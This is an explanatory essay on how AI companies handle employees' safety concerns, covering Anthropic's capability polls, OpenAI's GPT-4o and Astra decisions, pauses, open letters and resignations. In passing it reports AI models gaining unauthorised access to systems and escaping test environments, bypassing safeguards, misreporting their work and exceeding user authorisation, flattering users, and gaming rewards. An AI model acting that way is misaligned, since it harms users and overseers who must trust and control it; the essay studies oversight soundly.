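Staff can notice weaknesses that automated tests miss. In one test, Opus 4.6 made the training code for a small language model run 34 times faster, exceeding Anthropic's threshold of 4 times. But employees reported that it lost track of context in large codebases and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also found that the model failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

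Heavy users are also better informed than other employees, which is the best argument for how Anthropic chose people for the Opus 4.5 poll. Someone who has used a model for an afternoon may not know what it can do with good instructions. However, heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, as Anthropic acknowledged when it broadened the next sample. Reporting results for heavy users and other employees separately would be better than choosing between the two groups.

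Another defence of the survey, that it is only one input among several, holds for Opus 4.5 but much less for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic wrote that its determination "rests primarily" on the survey. Zvi reacted with "Yikes" in *Claude Opus 4.6*, although he agreed with the release under Anthropic's existing safeguards and thought other developers' systems were worse.

The Opus 4.6 poll mattered less than this suggests. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it was already applying, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had decided to publish a report on those risks anyway, partly to avoid relying on such a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that its case for Opus 4.6 being below the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

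METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but for reasons other than the staff poll. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The evidence from public use came only after Anthropic released the model, so it could not have informed the original decision.

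METR also pointed out that a model does not need to replace researchers completely to be dangerous. If it ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, AI progress could still speed up enormously. An employee asked whether such a model could replace an entry-level colleague might truthfully answer no.

### A limit set in advance

Before judging Opus 4.5, Anthropic set two conditions for counting its survey as evidence that the model was below the threshold. Fewer than half of the participants had to think the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and the median estimate of its effect on productivity had to be less than threefold. The rule was lenient, since 8 of the 18 participants could have said yes to automation without breaking it.

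Anthropic set no such limit for Opus 4.6, and said only that it would expect a model above the threshold to get many yes answers across most areas of research. The disputed follow-up made the result look more reassuring, but the old rule would have cleared Opus 4.6 even on the first answers, because 5 out of 16 is less than half and the median employee felt about twice as productive.

Mythos Preview might well have failed under the old limit of three. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. That figure is a geometric mean, not a median, and the surveys may have measured slightly different things.

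Anthropic argued that higher productivity does not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that AI progress would double only if the gain in productivity were about ten times larger. This argument about the new threshold is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic's own estimates, which outsiders can't easily check. A threshold is most useful if the company keeps it from one model to the next, or explains any change before seeing the new answers.

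### From a poll to one person's judgement

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying its safety framework, made the judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

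Anthropic published several examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving some code, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a better measurement by chance. Such examples are more informative than a bare yes or no because readers can see what went wrong. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limits, so they can't show how often it succeeds.

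Anthropic also checked early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each time, the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. The company acknowledged that checking only positive claims could bias this evidence. The Opus 4.6 follow-up had the same weakness.

OpenAI's framework also relies on the judgement of employees, namely the leaders on its Safety Advisory Group. They see more of the evidence than a typical survey respondent, but they may use the model less than engineers do.

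A published poll has an advantage over both arrangements because outsiders can examine the questions and count the answers. METR found the missing answer in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had shared the details with it. Similar scrutiny would be useful as the judgements become harder. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low that summer, but with noticeably less confidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review of that report but had not.

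## When concerns are acted on and when they are overridden

An employee at an AI developer who wants a test repeated or a launch postponed usually has to persuade someone who also has good reasons to go ahead. Five facts make such cases easier to compare: who raised the concern, what evidence they had, whom they told, what pressures there were against acting on it, and what the company decided. Outsiders can rarely establish all five, because most accounts come from either anonymous employees or the company itself.

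### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

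The employees objected to how OpenAI was treating the safety testing of GPT-4o, although they had not found anything dangerous and expected the model to pass. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, said he had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work at the company, so GPT-4o may not have been the first case.

A representative of the preparedness team gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He had realised that time would be short, and in April he spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would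 have little time to study the results. The representative thought a week had been enough but said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

The fallback plan made this only a partial override. It protected OpenAI against a bad test result, but not against a danger that hurried testers missed. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which OpenAI published three months after the launch, states that the company could deploy only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards. This rule didn't help the employees because it doesn't cover their complaint, which was how little time they had to work out the score.

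### An update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode a vaguer concern about an update to the same model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before each update, experienced staff do a "vibe check" by talking to the new version at length. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

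OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. The launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' less favourable impressions, and it launched the update.

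OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test relied on the same kind of user rating that had been used to train the update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes contributed to the problem because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both the reward and the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching this fault.

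The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was overriding the testers because of automated tests and A/B tests (Willison (2025)). Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, was more sympathetic to the people who made the decision. Odd models are common during development, testers often struggle to say what is wrong with them, and a launch team may have hundreds of other signals to consider.

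OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good.

### Years of warnings about security

Some OpenAI employees were worried about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters report of November 2026 carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to top leaders and the board. Staff could point out that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects they didn't work on. Staff also often modified the sandboxes in which they tested models, but OpenAI did not regularly review the sandboxes for security flaws.

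Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a close race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Tighter controls would also have changed a fairly open research culture, which helps the company attract researchers and develop new ideas.

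In 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. According to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), leaders told the staff and the board that April, but not the public, because the attacker had not reached any data about users or partners. The leaders saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. Later that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent board members his memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

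Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives before the Hugging Face attack to warn that model tests were poorly monitored, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The Times saw messages from the exchange. The employees said that the executives put the release schedule first and that OpenAI then introduced no additional security protocols. If they are right, the executives clearly overrode the warning, and the case is better documented than most. OpenAI said it took any security concerns seriously.

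Outsiders then demonstrated some of the weaknesses. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the shared code repository. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

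In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The timing suggests that the July incidents prompted the move, but no one has publicly explained how much the earlier warnings contributed. In November OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint" and raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

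Management had made some improvements before August by hiring Stuckey in October 2024 and restricting access to sensitive work. OpenAI also says the shared repository never contained its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some attackers in 2022, but an AI agent can now search through it, so the danger has grown. A manager could reasonably have accepted the risk in 2022, but should have reconsidered as agents improved.

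### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI made several cautious decisions in the summer of 2026, but it has said little about who asked for them. In July, it described giving a limited number of staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the failures.

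The two-week training pause in August had two stated reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also says that it did not restart its largest paused training run until 28 August.

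OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI's planned share sale added commercial pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic had argued days earlier, in a risk report, that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held.

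OpenAI's staff ran the tests that revealed Astra's abilities, but OpenAI does not say that any of them asked for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the company Every, saying there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, so his account is second-hand. Worried researchers may well have made the decision easier, but there is no published evidence that they caused it.

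In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after its latest model broke through new safeguards and reached the internet. A review found other cases that no one had noticed at the time. Here too, outsiders know what the model did but not what any employee said about it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The New York Times also attributed the decision to concerns raised by researchers.

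Test results supported the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The report doesn't name the evaluations. The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised.

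OpenAI had reasons to launch GPT-6.1 Astra despite the safety concerns. The model was less likely than before to give up on a hard task, and the company's annual developer conference was a day away. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain acknowledged that safety decisions involve a trade-off but said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

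It is unclear how hard the researchers had to argue. "Flagged" could mean that they spent weeks trying to stop the launch, or that they filed a routine test report and their managers agreed with it. The second would reflect better on OpenAI, because employees shouldn't need courage to report a bad test result.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. Anthropic does not say who proposed either measure.

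Anthropic says that in early April, before any of these incidents became public, its security team judged that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. This is the best example of a group of employees securing a disruptive decision on the basis of a forecast, though Anthropic doesn't describe how the team persuaded the company's leaders.

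Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff had been building new environments faster than they could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, reviewers found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer. The company is now making these warnings harder to dismiss.

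All of this comes from Anthropic's own post, which it published when it had reason to show that it had been careful. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, which could check some of the account.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Former xAI employees say safety concerns had little influence at the company. HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας* summarises a Washington Post investigation from February 2026 into Grok, xAI's chatbot. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reportedly pushed for new measures of success, such as how many seconds users stayed active. The company loosened its filters on sexual content and launched sexualised characters, despite internal warnings about legal and ethical risks. Its safety team had only a few members.

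Grok then produced large numbers of fake undressed images of real women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that tens of thousands of images appeared to show children. American and European authorities opened investigations, and xAI then announced stronger safeguards.

One former xAI employee said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). Musk instead attributed some of the departures to a restructuring intended to help the company work faster. A former xAI engineer has also alleged that the company fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). In October, a former xAI engineer made similar claims to the New York City Council (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). These allegations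 have not been established as fact.

The public evidence about Google mostly concerns pressure and reorganisation. Co-founder Sergey Brin urged Google DeepMind staff to move faster at a meeting in April 2026, according to *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters article carried by The Indian Express. Google declined to answer questions about staff concerns. It also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which raised fears that the team would lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. If employees objected before Google made the decision, their arguments are not public.

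Reuters also found that Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months because the model lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. A company that will wait two months for better performance could also wait for a safety test, if its leaders thought the test was worth the delay.

Meta, like Google and Anthropic, has reported that its models escaped from test environments. The New York Times mentions Meta's case only in passing and doesn't say which employees noticed the escapes or what they asked for, so its coverage doesn't show how Meta treats employees' concerns.

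### What the successful concerns had in common

The table compares the best-documented cases. Where it says "not stated", the published accounts don't show that any employee asked for the decision.

| Case | Who raised it, and with whom | Evidence | What pressed the other way | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Safety staff, with leaders including Murati | Too little time to test | Launch date | Launch after a week of tests, with a fallback plan |
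| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers, with the people deciding on the launch | Impressions | Good scores and user ratings | Launch, then withdrawal |
| OpenAI's security, 2022–26 | Staff, with leaders and the board | Known weaknesses, a secret break-in | Competition, open culture | Some improvements, then a large effort in August 2026 |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees, with top executives | Gaps in monitoring | Release schedule | No new protocols |
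| OpenAI's August pause | Not stated | Public incident, Critical threshold | Cost and delay | Two-week pause |
| OpenAI's September pause | Not stated | Model bypassed safeguards | Delay | Training paused |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers; recipient not stated | Two worse safety results | October launch | Release shelved |
| Anthropic's security, April 2026 | Security team; recipient not stated | Forecast of growing exposure | Product and research work | About 150 engineers moved |
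| Anthropic's training environments, summer 2026 | Not stated | Incidents | Delay to training | Pause of several weeks |
| Grok's filters | Unnamed staff; recipient not stated | Legal and ethical risks | User engagement | Filters loosened; safeguards promised after an outcry |

These cases broadly support the idea that a concern needs a measurement, a written threshold or a public incident behind it to be acted on. The OpenAI employees who had only impressions or complaints about the process were overridden to keep a launch date or a release schedule. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra also faced a launch date, but they had two bad test results to support their concern.

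Public incidents seem to have had the strongest influence. OpenAI's leaders knew about the 2023 break-in, but there is no sign that they responded on anything like the scale of August 2026. At xAI, internal warnings about the filters failed to bring change, and the company promised safeguards after a public outcry. A widely known incident shows executives that a risk is real and makes doing nothing more damaging to the company. These effects are hard to separate, because OpenAI's models had become much more dangerous by 2026, which was a good reason to react more strongly.

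The effect of written thresholds is harder to assess. OpenAI's Critical threshold gave it a reason to slow down even though Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. But the attack came first, and we can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused training because of the threshold alone. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out. It still paused its riskier training environments that summer. Anthropic evidently didn't need a written promise to make a limited pause, though the old promise might have required a broader one.

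Measurements help only if they measure the right thing. In April 2025, a correct concern was overridden partly on the basis of measurements. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 to a similar problem with its own incidents: its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. An employee who senses a new kind of problem will often have no data to support her, because nobody has built a test for it yet.

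The idea also leaves out authority. People may need less evidence for a concern when they can act on it themselves. Anthropic's security team had only a forecast, but it could direct other people's work, while OpenAI's testers in 2025 could only report their impressions to whoever made the decision.

Ten cases can't prove any of this, particularly as seven come from one company. Most of the cautious decisions also fell between April and September 2026, when models were improving quickly and the public was paying more attention. Either change could explain why companies became more careful.

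### Management's side

Executives who override a concern may be balancing it against another one. Staff who worried about OpenAI's security wanted fewer people to see its research, while the safety researchers it fired in October wanted trusted outsiders to see more of it. Both groups had good reasons, but a rule that fully satisfied one would have frustrated the other.

A delay can also harm safety. OpenAI's August restrictions held up some of its own safety and alignment research. It then tried to move that research to secure systems before other work. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Postponing Astra therefore kept people using a model that had behaved worse in that test. This is not a strong argument against the delay, because OpenAI designed the test and ran it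 without the usual safeguards, and Astra could do far more damage if it did misbehave.

Some concerns are mistaken. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which 5 would harm users. Its testers say that 4 of the 5 harmful updates and 19 of the 95 good ones feel wrong. Only 4 of their 23 concerns, or about 17 per cent, are correct. A manager who has seen the other 19 prove unfounded may understandably stop listening to the testers.

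She would often be wrong to do so, because the right choice depends on the damage a missed fault would do as well as on the testers' record. If a harmful launch does ten times as much damage as a delay, and the delay would reveal the fault, the expected damage from launching an update that the testers dislike is 10 × 4/23, or about 1.7 times that of a delay. She should wait, even though the testers are wrong more than four times out of five. If a harmful launch does only four times as much damage as a delay, the expected damage is about 0.7 times that of a delay, and she should launch.

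A manager can also look for a less disruptive precaution than a full delay. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI had an older version ready. After the 2025 failure, it proposed letting volunteers try some updates before everyone else. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, a sign that it was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic threw away three days of training, a small enough loss for weak evidence to justify, and continued from an earlier version of the model.

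### The concerns that leave no record

The known cases overrepresent overridden concerns that ended badly, because employees have reason to discuss these cases and reporters to cover them. People outside the company are unlikely to hear about a problem that a manager fixes quickly or an overridden concern that turns out to be mistaken.

Suppose a company receives 100 serious concerns in a year. It resolves 60 and overrides 40, and 8 of the overrides end badly. Reporters learn of half the bad endings, but only 2 per cent of the harmless overrides and 1 per cent of the resolved concerns:

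| Type of concern | Actual number | Chance of becoming public | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden, ended badly | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Overridden, ended harmlessly | 32 | 2% | 0.64 |
| Resolved | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | | 5.24 |

A reader of the news would think the company far more reckless than it was. The company overrode 40 per cent of all concerns, but about 89 per cent of the public cases would be overrides. About three quarters of the public cases would have ended badly, compared with 8 per cent of all concerns.

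The same bias affects how people judge the employees. OpenAI's testers look perceptive because the update they disliked went wrong. Over the previous year, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It has not said how many of those also felt off to the testers, so outsiders can't tell how good the testers' instincts were.

Companies also choose what to publish, which can make them look better than they are. Anthropic's three lost days of training became public only because the company mentioned them six months later in a post defending its record. It had no similar reason to list the times it decided to continue. Companies have an interest in presenting a pause as their leaders' own decision, so they may leave out the employees who asked for it.

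Secrecy makes comparisons between companies especially unreliable. In November 2026, Google researchers bound by confidentiality agreements were asking to be allowed to discuss AI risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Many more overrides are known at OpenAI than at Google, which may partly be because OpenAI's staff talk to reporters a lot and Google's staff can say little.

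A company could correct for much of this by keeping a register of safety concerns. Staff would record each concern, the evidence and the decision before anyone knew the outcome. An outside reviewer could draw 50 entries at random, find out what happened, and publish the totals without revealing names or technical secrets. The register would still miss concerns that employees kept to themselves, but it would include those that were mistaken and those that a manager resolved quickly.

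## Open letters, organised pressure and resignations

If raising a concern individually doesn't work, employees can raise it together or, as a last resort, resign. How much either achieves depends largely on what the company would lose.

AI developers rely on a fairly small number of people with rare skills. Suppose twelve engineers know how to keep a company's largest training run going. If one resigns, the other eleven can cover while the company looks for a replacement. If ten resign in the same week, the run may stop for months. Threatening to resign together is also safer for each engineer, because a company can more easily fire one critic than ten engineers it needs.

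Staff also have credibility with the public. They have seen the unreleased models, and they usually make money when their employer does well, so outsiders can't easily dismiss their warnings as uninformed or as an attack by a rival.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more likely to speak up first. Managers listen more to people who might leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about the decline tend to go first. A failing state school, for example, may lose the parents who would have complained most.

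### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The most powerful use of staff leverage at an AI developer so far was in support of a dismissed chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, employees were threatening in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter. By the end of Tuesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

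The employees were in an unusually strong position. Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without losing their salaries, and if they did, the board would have had hardly anyone to run the company. The number of signatures was also public. An employee afraid to be among the first twenty to sign risked very little as the five hundredth, and by then might have worried more about being one of the few who had not signed.

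Money is one explanation for why so many signed. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees who planned to sell had a financial reason to want him back.

There are other explanations. Many employees trusted Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it dismissed him. Someone who cared mainly about safety could also have thought that a mass move to Microsoft would be worse, because the same people would continue the same work without a non-profit board above them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 podcast that employees had believed they must choose between Altman's return and the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Her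 account may be accurate, but it makes her own defeat look better.

A signature doesn't show which of these reasons mattered to the signer. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return. He also co-led the superalignment team, so he probably didn't sign because he opposed caution.

It is unclear whether the board acted because of safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's investigation, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Still, the directors were responsible for restraining OpenAI if its mission required it, and staff forced most of them out within five days. The board still has the formal power to reverse the chief executive's decisions to release models, but directors who remember November 2023 may hesitate to use it against a popular chief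 executive.

### Google and Project Maven

Google employees had used similar leverage to push for caution five years earlier. Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In 2018 around 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

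Only about one in twenty Google employees signed, compared with nine in ten at OpenAI. Google also gave up much less. The contract was tiny by its standards, and it needed AI researchers who had plenty of other offers, so it could easily have lost more by keeping the contract than by dropping it.

In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons after less than seven years, and its leaders cited global competition over AI. Project Maven had continued with other contractors, notably Palantir, so the protest had affected Google's work more than the US military's capabilities. Google had also become less tolerant of protesters. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, though it said they had disrupted its offices.

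Google could drop the promise because no law or contract held it to its principles. Many of the employees who had demanded the principles had probably left by then, and those who joined later had not taken part in the campaign. Staff who win such a promise need a way to defend it years later.

### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burga, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*, TIME, 2024). Six signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind, was among those who signed by name.

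The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to any regulation. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested pay to punish it.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
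3. It will let staff raise these concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth promise is the most demanding for a company, because the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. An executive could fear that anyone whose complaint was rejected would feel free to publish secret documents. The signatories answered that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one exists. A company could therefore reduce the danger of leaks by building a channel that people trust.

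The thirteen signatories, most of whom had already left their companies, could not threaten to stop work and had only their credibility to rely on. They got some of what they wanted. OpenAI had dropped its usual non-disparagement clause a few weeks before the letter, after press coverage of its exit agreements. It published its reporting policy that October, and California later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. None of these changes required a company to delay a model. The fourth promise the letter asked for, which could have exposed a company's secrets, remains largely unmet.

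### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group of staff signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They pointed out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

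The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it came out, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count later rose to 1,386, including 394 from OpenAI. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early breakdown by Andrew Trask, who counted the names on the website and took the number of employees from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
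|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and they include recruiters and salespeople, who may never have seen the letter. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on prominent people, so the share among senior researchers was probably far higher. Even with all 394 signatures, OpenAI's share would be less than 4 per cent of Trask's headcount, but the other 96 per cent did not necessarily disagree.

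A signature also does not show that an employee wants slower AI development. The organisers asked only for the ability to slow down, so people with very different opinions could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

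None of the signatories promised to resign or refuse any work if the government did nothing. Signing took little courage at some companies, because employees were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Zvi noticed that staff of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were missing, but they may have disagreed, been afraid or not been asked.

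OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Anthropic pointed to its June research on AI that improves itself. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Because so many executives signed, the letter looks more like a joint request to the government by staff and employers than pressure by staff on their employers.

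The letter could still make dissent easier inside the companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed it partly to create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An engineer who had thought only her team was worried could now see hundreds of colleagues' names, and her manager could see them too. She might find it easier to ask for another week of tests.

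### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

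Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That made him more credible, and his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. But he still owned OpenAI shares. At a Stanford University event in November, he called them "blood money" but said that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

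His resignation is better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of anything Anthropic did wrong. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

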